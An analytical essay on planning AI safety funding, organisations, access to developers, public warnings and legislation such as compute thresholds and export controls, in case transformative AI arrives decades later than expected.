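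The grants don't explain everything these people did later. Bostrom had already published *Superintelligence*, and Christiano was already committed to the problem. The competition probably mattered more for established academics, who could try safety research without giving up their usual work. They could also drop it easily when the money ran out, and a table of famous names leaves most of them out. Eleven years is less than half of a 25-year wait, and interest in AI grew through nearly all of those eleven years. So the grants are decent evidence that people adapt better than projects, but they don't show whether people stay when the subject goes out of fashion.

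### Saving for later

A funder who expects a long wait can invest the money and spend it when the problem is clearer. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for this. Investors demand interest partly because they would rather have money now than later. A funder who cares as much about people in 2051 as about people in 2026 doesn't have that preference, and so earns interest for a delay they don't mind. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $3.4 million in 25 years.

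Other donors strengthen the argument. If impatient donors will pay for the best projects now, a patient funder's money does more good once theirs has run out. Trammell therefore treats the timing of spending as a game between funders, whereas Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the spending. Trammell also found errors in their model that he thought made its numbers unreliable. For instance, the value of last-minute spending depended on whether they counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no last-minute spending.

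Forethought adds a reason for saving money that is specific to AI. Hiring people quickly is hard, but once AI systems can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled AI workers as it can afford. Money saved until then might buy far more research than it could in 2026.

The money may be lost before it is needed, or its new owners may want to spend it on something else. If there is a 2% chance each year of losing the whole fund, the expected value of that $1 million after 25 years is $2.0 million instead of $3.4 million. If the chance is 5% a year, the expected value is $940,000.

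Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent to young tradesmen and largely left to grow for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held roughly $4.5 million and $2 million, but the apprenticeship system they were meant to support had not survived, and the cities had to find other uses for the money. Trustees can also deliberately change a fund's direction. Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it had lost sight of the capitalism that created its wealth.

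Saving also means giving up early growth in the number of people in the field. Forethought puts the past annual growth of effective altruism, the movement from which much of the safety field came, at 10–25%. Over 25 years, even 10% growth produces about three times as much as the 5% return above. On those figures, a funder should pay for recruitment first and save only what the field can't use well. But an ordinary investment fund would do better if too many people left. In the workforce example, the field stops growing if 15% leave each year.

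### Money that depends on AI companies

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion in the effective altruism community, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's collapse the next month wiped out his share. Some groups then had to worry about money they had already received, and the bankruptcy estate looked into $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic for about $500 million, which the estate sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. In 2026 the stake would have been worth many times the sale price.

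Safety funding is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the field's largest funder, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that it had supplied two thirds of all spending up to 2022. Bergal, who works there, says the team that funds training and recruitment gave away over $150 million in 2025, using a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff. In a 2023 survey of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% named a project that this team had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal offers this as evidence that recruitment works, but it is equally good evidence that the whole supply of new researchers could be damaged if a single funder changed its mind. Coefficient Giving's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues for a wider range of donors.

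Having more donors would help less if all their wealth came from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient's main backer with Cari Tuna, made his fortune at Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that will probably go to safety. There is no public figure for how much of the field's future money depends on AI shares, but it could easily be most of it.

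Relying heavily on AI shares suits alignment funders badly if transformative AI comes late. In a technical stall or a funding collapse, those shares would crash just as researchers learned that they needed funding for another twenty years. Suppose a $1 billion fund spends $40 million a year and earns no investment returns. If 80% of it is in AI shares and they fall by 90%, $280 million is left, enough for seven years. With only 20% in AI shares, the same fall leaves $820 million, enough for about twenty years.

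Selling some of the shares is sensible insurance, though founders and employees of private companies often can't sell when they want to. A respectable argument for holding them is that they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. But Forethought doubts that the field could usefully spend most of its money if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, because there would be too little time to start projects and train people. If so, the shares would be worth most when extra money is least useful.

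The dependence matters less if the delay has another cause. If AI is capable but its effects come slowly, the companies may stay profitable for decades. A deliberate slowdown would probably lower their share prices, but governments that had agreed to one would have a reason to pay for safety research themselves.

### When AI stops looking urgent

Much of the field's recent growth came from public excitement about language models, and that growth can reverse quickly. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2004 but only about 38,000 in 2009, after the dot-com crash had put students off, even though the internet kept growing. Students were responding to the job market and the news, and they would probably do the same if AI companies collapsed, even if transformative AI were still on its way.

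People already in the field might leave too. Somebody who gave up another career because they expected AI to take over by 2030 may feel foolish in 2035. Others will run out of money. Even during a boom, one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

Planning for an early arrival can make the later gap worse. A commenter on Bergal's post expects AI to overtake top human experts by about 2028 and would already put less effort into reaching people at the start of their careers. That makes sense if the forecast is right, but if AI arrives in 2051, the students nobody recruited in 2027 would be in their mid-forties, about the age when people run laboratories and government departments.

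MATS tries not to depend on one arrival date for transformative AI. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd compares the programme to an index fund with a few long shots. The host asks whether someone who expects AI in 2063 still has a place in the field, and Kidd says there is plenty of room, because AI systems may be able to do decades of slow research in a short time. That is a good reason to fund slow research, but it still assumes AI will arrive fairly soon. A programme that took 2063 seriously would also consider whether its trainees could earn a living through a long slump.

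Some alignment researchers could easily leave the field for ten years and return, because other employers would pay them to keep developing their skills. Banks and hospitals will need computer security whatever happens to AI, and aircraft makers already pay for formal verification. Statisticians and lawyers are also widely employable. Someone who knows only the internals of current language models would have a harder time after a technical stall, because the employers who want that knowledge would be laying people off. Specialists in agent foundations have few outside employers even now, apart from universities.

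80,000 Hours warns that recruiting and training people for AI safety offers relatively weak credentials outside the field, though it thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills stay useful. The people best able to rebuild the field might therefore find it hardest to get related jobs in the meantime.

People who leave the field may also stay interested in it. One MATS alumnus was a postdoc in an unrelated subject and still thought about alignment in the evenings. Keeping in touch with people like that would cost very little. Kairos, which supports university safety groups, is building a database of trainees and job applicants who agree to be listed. It is meant to help with hiring now, but if somebody keeps it up to date, it could be more useful in 2045, when a revived field might quickly need a few hundred experienced people.

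## Safety organisations, their access and their reputation

A list of former researchers will be useful in 2045 only if some organisation still exists to hire them. That organisation will also need AI companies to give it access and the public to believe what it says. During a long wait, organisations can close or change their purpose, their contacts inside companies can leave, and people can stop listening to warnings that didn't come true on time.

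### How long organisations last

Most AI safety organisations are less than ten years old, so nobody knows how many will survive for 25. The best long record of survival covers international governmental organisations, meaning those that at least three states founded and that have a permanent office and regular meetings. States founded 561 of these between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, after lasting 23 years on average.

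That average makes them look more fragile than they are, because it leaves out the 343 survivors. Only 8% of the 561 died within ten years of their founding, and about 20% within twenty. Deaths were also concentrated in certain decades, with 29% of existing organisations dying in the 1940s, around 5% in the 1980s, and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Organisations with worldwide membership outlasted regional ones, and technical or scientific bodies outlasted economic ones.

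An organisation can also survive while achieving little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members into the living, the dead and "zombies", which stay open but make little progress. An organisation counted as dead in any year that the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. It counted as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with one another than economists would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them and their shared languages, borders and colonial history. Between 1948 and 2013, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

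Trade is a rough test, because a war or a recession can reduce it whatever the organisation does. It also misses organisations that change their purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little for free trade but turned to security in 1990 and became known for effective peacekeeping. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate category from stagnation and decline, and compares each organisation's meetings and activities with those in its past.

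Combining the two records gives a rough forecast. If 80% of organisations last twenty years and 58% of those still open are alive in Gray's sense, about 46% will still be doing their job after twenty years. That figure is probably too high for AI safety groups, since most have no treaty behind them and many depend on one funder.

When an organisation closes, some of its work and expertise often survives. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, looked at 26 major international organisations that had closed. Other institutions took over all the work of nine and part of the work or assets of another twelve, and only five disappeared completely. Many League of Nations officials moved to places such as Princeton and London, and helped to design the institutions that followed the Second World War. But governments had strong reasons to replace organisations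 this important, whereas a small charity that closes may have nobody to take over its work.

### Closure and drift at AI safety organisations

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was one of the first academic centres to study the risks of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. According to the institute's account, the philosophy faculty barred it from fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lack of money wasn't the main problem, as Open Philanthropy had recommended more than £13 million in grants in 2018.

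The institute closed because its host controlled what it needed to operate, and a larger grant would not have changed that. The institute still had a purpose, and much of its work continued elsewhere. Its AI governance group had become an independent non-profit in 2021, and other researchers took their ideas and contacts to new jobs.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. In July 2023, the company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said that spreading the researchers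 across the company would help it meet its safety goals.

Some of that research continued at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which Leike joined. But OpenAI no longer had a group whose leaders could demand resources for a problem that wasn't urgent for that year's products. Such a group is particularly easy to lose during a long delay, because its budget competes every year with things that customers will pay for now.

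The British and American governments both created AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities and to fund alignment research, so its purpose changed less than the new name suggested, at least for people worried about transformative AI.

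Britain's AI Security Institute is well placed at the end of 2026. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute was one of the bodies behind a set of government measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 29 November it wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

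This closeness to ministers has risks too. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose, and describes it as trying to strike a delicate balance between keeping Britain in touch with the leading AI powers and answering louder calls for regulation. An institute that relies on AI companies to give it access voluntarily has a reason to avoid annoying them, which would be awkward if it had to enforce rules against them.

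The American institute has changed more. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had asked why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

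The White House has also taken more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

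Under Gray's definition, an organisation is a zombie only if its output falls short of its goals. The US centre may still be testing models and reporting privately, so the missing publications don't prove that it has stagnated, but outsiders can't tell without them. The centre has also had three names in three years, which isn't a good sign. Gray found that stagnating organisations often change their names to seem new, as cooperation efforts in Central Asia did repeatedly over about twenty years.

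| Organisation | Closed? | Change of purpose | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Yes, after 19 years | Little | Its ideas, its people and a separate governance centre |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Yes, after 10 months | None before it closed | Some of the research, at two companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Moderate, towards security | Testing and alignment research |
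| US testing centre | No | Larger, towards competitiveness and the White House | Testing, though outsiders can't see the results |

An organisation can also change its purpose deliberately, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it moved from theory to policy. The organisation survived, but a donor who had funded theory that might take decades lost the work they were paying for.

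### What keeps an organisation going

A public body is harder to abolish if it is established in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the American centre into law. British ministers promised in 2024 to give their institute a statutory footing, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A law could keep the American centre open and still leave it with no director and nothing to publish. To prevent drift as well as closure, the law would need to guarantee a budget, set a term of office for the director and require the centre to report.

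A larger permanent staff probably also helps an organisation survive. *Institutional design for a post liberal order* (2021) compared the survival of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found that the size of the permanent staff was the only significant predictor of which ones died. But governments may hire more people for the organisations they already intend to keep, so adding staff wouldn't necessarily make an institute last longer.

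Staff quality and independence matter more for avoiding the zombie state. One of Gray's examples is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation based in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was fairly prosperous when CARICOM began, but later became poorer and more violent. Consultants found in 2012 that young staff tended to stay just long enough to improve their CVs, while many of the committed senior staff were past retirement age. A safety institute could have the same problem after fifteen years without a breakthrough in AI, especially if companies paid several times as much.

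An evaluator benefits most from having several funders if they are of different kinds, such as a government, a charity and customers who pay for security testing. But paying customers make it less independent, so it should be able to survive losing any one of them. It should also own its name and employ its own staff, which the Future of Humanity Institute could not do within the university.

Like shared tools, safety organisations are easier to keep funded if somebody needs their work this year, for instance to find weaknesses in hospital computers. But this work could displace alignment research. A sensible compromise would be to reserve a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for alignment research with no immediate customer.

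### Why access to developers perishes

Safety groups want access to AI companies so they can test models before release, read internal evidence and talk to the people making decisions. METR needed this kind of access to investigate Anthropic. Such access loses its value quickly because it depends on particular people at a particular company.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and left in November 2023, after staff and investors forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed as chief executive. The influence that began with the grant and a board seat had therefore mostly gone within seven years. Meanwhile, some OpenAI staff had left to found Anthropic.

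A safety organisation can lose its access to an AI company in at least three ways: its contact can leave, new leaders can end the arrangement, or another company can overtake that company. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chances of these are 20%, 10% and 10% respectively. The chance that access is still useful after a year is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65%, which gives a half-life of about 1.6 years. A written agreement with the company removes the first risk and raises the half-life to 3.3 years. Cook and Corlouer's guess for influence, 2.8 years, is between the two. With or without the agreement, the chance that access is still useful after 25 years is less than 1%.

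A legal right to inspect whichever company is leading would last much longer, because it wouldn't depend on any one contact, chief executive or company. If there were a 3% chance each year that politicians repealed it, about 47% of its expected value would remain after 25 years. The government would still need inspectors who understood what they were looking at.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 illustrates the risk of relying on individual employees. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse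 the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. In either case, an outside evaluator can lose its contacts in a day. If OpenAI is right, clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators could have prevented the dispute. If the researchers are right, evaluators would also need a right to information that the company couldn't withdraw by firing someone.

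Access to governments has the same weakness. American testing depends on companies' cooperation. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies have agreed to or how easily they could stop. A new president could also replace most of the officials involved, and a president elected in 2048 might not know about the arrangement at all.

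Personal contacts have an advantage over formal ones because they can move between companies. When Leike went to Anthropic, people who had known him at OpenAI gained a contact at another leading company. A group that knows fifty researchers across ten companies will therefore lose access more slowly than the calculation above implies. But most of those researchers will have retired or changed careers by 2051, and in a technical stall many would leave the industry much sooner. If transformative AI comes late, a published account of how an inspection worked would be more useful than personal contacts. A later group could use its record of the contract, the questions and the mistakes to negotiate a new inspection.

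### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Many people in the field worry that a warning tied to a date will discredit them when the date passes. If prominent researchers predict disaster for 2027, then for 2032 and 2040, politicians might ignore a correct warning in 2050. The damage could spread to researchers who never gave a date, since the public won't distinguish between them.

Weather warnings provide the best evidence, because forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the area warned. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between places), tornadoes killed 12–29% more people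 and injured 14–32% more, after controlling for factors such as tornado strength.

These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. Places with many false alarms could also differ from other places in ways the study didn't measure. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were. However, people may not respond to a real warning the way they say they would in a survey.

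An experiment avoids some of these problems, although the stakes are much lower. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads. They lost a lot if they didn't treat the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it was wrong. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms didn't significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the advice came with the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions.

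Frequent false alarms can probably do harm, but people are more forgiving of them than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI, though. A tornado warning comes from an official service, takes little effort to obey and proves right or wrong within an hour. Warnings about AI can take decades to test, would be very expensive to act on, and often come from people who want particular laws.

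A failed earthquake prediction is a closer comparison in one respect, because it was tied to a date. Iben Browning, a business consultant, gave roughly even odds of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States within about two days of 3 December 1990. Seismologists rejected his method, but many schools closed and reporters gathered in New Madrid. No major earthquake occurred. In later surveys, the sociologist John Farley and colleagues found that people in the region generally still expected a damaging earthquake one day and had kept up some of their preparations.

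This is mildly reassuring, but only one predicted date had failed. The region had suffered enormous earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, so people could believe the fault was dangerous without trusting Browning. But nobody has yet seen a misaligned AI take over, so the public depends much more on the credibility of the people giving the warning.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction of 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most prominent recent warning with a date. Eli Lifland explains the choice of year in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When work on the scenario began in early 2024, 2027 was about the median year in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that could automate all human work. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but 2027 was still about the most likely year, and changing the date throughout the story would have taken a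 lot of work.

Lifland's own median was later, at 2030 for a superhuman coder, which is an earlier milestone than general AI. The title left all of this out, and Lifland says it helped draw more attention to the exact year than the team had expected. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. Journalists also credited Kokotajlo with numbers that the website labelled as Lifland's, probably because Kokotajlo was better known. The group has since put Kokotajlo's numbers on the front page to avoid this confusion.

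Kokotajlo then moved his median for AGI from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland moved his dates one to three years later. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported this under a headline about an expert delaying the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the AI Futures Project published a post the same month to correct common misunderstandings. In April the group moved its dates earlier in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By November it again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

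The full forecasts changed much less than the headline years, so someone who saw only the headline years could reasonably conclude that the forecasters kept changing their minds. Even after moving his median to 2030, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In early 2026 his 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. If superintelligence arrived in 2051, it would be well inside both ranges, but most people would still say that *AI 2027* had been wrong by 24 years.

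### Whether the attention was worth it

People who like vivid scenarios reply that a careful forecast can't prepare anyone if nobody reads it. *AI 2027* got a bigger reaction than Lifland expected, at about the 90th percentile of his guesses. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, after the forecast dates had changed, so the changes had not ruined his standing. Lifland thinks that people who entered the field because of the scenario understand the danger more clearly than they otherwise would have.

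Safety organisations can also be right to warn about something that probably won't happen by a given date. If there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, an early warning is worthwhile when its benefit in that case is more than four times the harm it does in the other 80%. The benefit could easily be that large, because governments would otherwise have had almost no time to prepare. People who joined the field because of the warning may also stay in it if AI comes late, which would reduce the harm.

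Still, the forecasters who get the attention suffer only part of that harm. A university researcher who has never named a year may find it harder to get a grant in 2035 because politicians remember the predictions about 2027. The harm also grows with each failed date, and the evidence from weather warnings gives little idea of how the public would react to the fourth or fifth. *AI 2027* was probably worth publishing, but the same story might have been nearly as useful without a year in its title. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote, and several with different dates would have made the uncertainty more obvious. The group's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, again has a single year in its title, though a much later one.

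A range is harder to portray as a failed prediction, and the road-salting experiment suggests that people can use probabilities when they have to make a decision. One way to present Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast is by American presidential terms. He gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. An official can quickly see from these figures that it would be a mistake to prepare only for the current term or to wait for the next one.

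Forecasters can say that transformative AI might arrive before 2030 and will probably arrive before 2040. Most people want a single year and find a range vague, but this wording is short enough for a newspaper to quote in full. Forecasters should also say in advance what they would conclude if 2040 passed without transformative AI, and keep their old forecasts online. A group that could show in 2041 that it had published a 24% chance of a late arrival would be in a much better position than one that had to explain what it had really meant.

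## Laws, computing thresholds and treaties

Most of the officials who heard the warnings of 2026 will have left office by 2051, but the laws they passed may still be in force, which makes legislation attractive to anyone planning for a long wait. However, a law can also remain in force for decades after it has stopped being effective. AI law is especially vulnerable to this because some of its most important rules depend on how much computing a company used to train a model.

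### How long a law lasts

Popular laws tend to last, but they would probably have passed sooner or later anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference one vote makes. To get around this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that voters in American states narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. A measure that wins with 50.5% is probably much like one that loses with 49.5%, so if the winners are far more likely to be in force decades later, the result of the vote is probably the reason.

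According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a policy raised its chance of operating 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of those that failed had passed at a later attempt, which is the kind of redundancy described earlier. Freitas-Groff estimates a larger effect, around 60 points, for a successful campaign that nobody else would have run.

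The effect has a half-life of about 50 years, and it fades more slowly after the first few decades. At a constant rate of decay, 71% would remain after 25 years. Cook and Corlouer's model, which counts laws as a form of influence, leaves 0.2% after the same 25 years, so anyone using it for a long wait should treat laws separately.

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention after the vote, and hardly anyone cares enough to reopen the question, whichever side won. Persistence was similar across political topics, and important policies lasted about as well as trivial ones.

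AI laws will probably last less well, because people are unlikely to stop paying attention to AI. In the referendum data, measures that got a lot of news coverage beforehand, or that directly affected many people, persisted somewhat less. In Congress, failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form, so winning the first time matters less. How long a policy lasts also depends on its legal form. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it after less than 15 months. Freitas-Groff also warns that policies are so persistent that changes in technology may make them useless before they are repealed.

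### Thresholds that stop working

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). These models get the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. The company must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

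California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish their safety plans and usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law may face a court challenge, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

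Legislators had a good reason to choose computing. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after 20 years it has fallen by a factor of 2^20, or about a million:

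10^25 / 2^20 ≈ 10^19

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. 10,000 of these chips would take about a month to do 10^25 operations, while a single chip would take about seven hours to do 10^19. The law would still be in force, but it would no longer apply to a system with the ability that had worried lawmakers.

Halving every year is slower than the best-known estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table extends those rates for 20 years.

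| Computing needed halves every | Operations after 20 years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 7 × 10^19 | 2 days |
| 12 months | 10^19 | 7 hours |
| 8 months | 10^16 | Under half a minute |
| 5 months | 4 × 10^10 | Under a thousandth of a second |

The last row is absurd, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend that far. A model that can answer medical questions has to store many facts, and training has to process at least enough text to contain them. Researchers may also have found the easiest savings already. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so small training runs have improved much more slowly. If that is right, a rogue group with a few chips will benefit less than the table implies. Even so, a threshold set in 2024 could easily be wrong by a factor of thousands in 2044.

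A fixed threshold would probably still cover the first transformative AI if it descends from language models. Leading companies have mostly used better methods to build more capable models while spending more on computing, so the first such system will probably use far more than 10^26 operations. The rule would fail some years later, when a small company could reproduce that system below the threshold. Meanwhile, it would cover a growing number of ordinary models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations.

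After a technical stall, even the first transformative system might fall below the thresholds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Over 30 years that comes to about 10^24 operations, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would fall below both thresholds. The estimate is very rough, but it shows that AI trained with fewer than 10^25 operations isn't necessarily harmless.

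Faster hardware has made computing thresholds in American export law outdated before. In the 1990s the law restricted sales of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. By 1999 Apple could advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough for the government to treat as a weapon. Officials repeatedly raised the limit, from a few billion operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. These revisions kept the rule in force, but each one allowed sales of machines that officials had considered dangerous a few years earlier.

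### Rules that age better

The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of parliament, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. The Commission can also apply the strictest rules to a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many people use it. California's law is less flexible. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators have to pass them. The EU's approach is probably better for a long wait, if a competent agency still exists to use the power. But an agency under pressure from industry could use the same power to exempt almost everyone.

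Liability law doesn't have to be rewritten for each new technology, because a judge can ask whether a company took reasonable care with a language model just as with a steam boiler. What counts as reasonable care changes as engineers learn what precautions to take. But courts usually act after the harm, and they can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, or for one that leaves nobody to sue. Legislators can also weaken liability for decades. In 1957 Congress limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. It intended the limit to last ten years, but the latest extension runs to 2065.

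Rules that require companies to report AI accidents are useful over decades because the records accumulate, but how long they stay useful depends on what triggers a report. If a company must report accidents only with models trained using more than 10^26 operations, the records will miss more accidents as smaller models become dangerous. A rule triggered by the harm itself would stay useful longer. Companies also choose what to put in their reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

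The same brief includes whistleblower protection among the ways to check companies' claims about their AI. Such laws can last a long time. The American False Claims Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and people still use it against drug companies and software contractors. It lets those who expose fraud against the government share the money recovered. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would be safer to protect anyone working on AI, whatever the size of the model. Whistleblower protection will be least useful if training eventually becomes so cheap that one person can do it alone, with no colleagues who could report it.

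### What Campos advised in 2022

In 2022 Siméon Campos, who worked on AI governance, set out how strategy should depend on whether AGI came before or after 2030. Campos thought that if it came before 2030, one of the existing AI companies would probably build it, and gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect in time. Campos therefore favoured persuading the few companies that mattered to take security seriously, and using the concentrated supply of chips as a point of control.

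Campos expected that if AGI came after 2030, several governments and many more companies would be in the race. There would probably be more chip suppliers, and China would be more likely to lead than if AGI came earlier. Campos thought these conditions favoured general recruitment, building a safety community in China and, with less confidence, working with national governments.

Four years later, the part about national policy looks half right. Campos used "strong" effect to mean something like forcing companies to keep their best models disconnected from other computers during training, and neither the EU's law nor California's does that. But both laws passed well before 2030, and they may be worth more if AGI comes late. Campos also leaned towards not publicising the danger if AGI was close, fearing that governments would join the race. ChatGPT, released only weeks earlier, soon made that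 advice impossible to follow.

The advice on chips needs the most revision. Security features built into chips take years to design and mandate, and then several more to reach most of the chips in use, so they are more worth pursuing if transformative AI comes late than if it comes early. This holds only as long as the chip supply stays concentrated, as it has so far. According to the United Nations brief, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

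### Export controls may change sign

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the case for the controls is that Chinese companies will have less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and the American lead will give a cautious government some room to slow down.

Over decades, the controls could have the opposite effect. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50%, and called the controls a failure. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But China's government also announced a third state fund for the chip industry in 2024, worth about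 $47 billion.

Export controls on satellites are a worrying precedent. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. A European manufacturer responded with a satellite it advertised as free of American parts and sold it to Chinese customers. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013.

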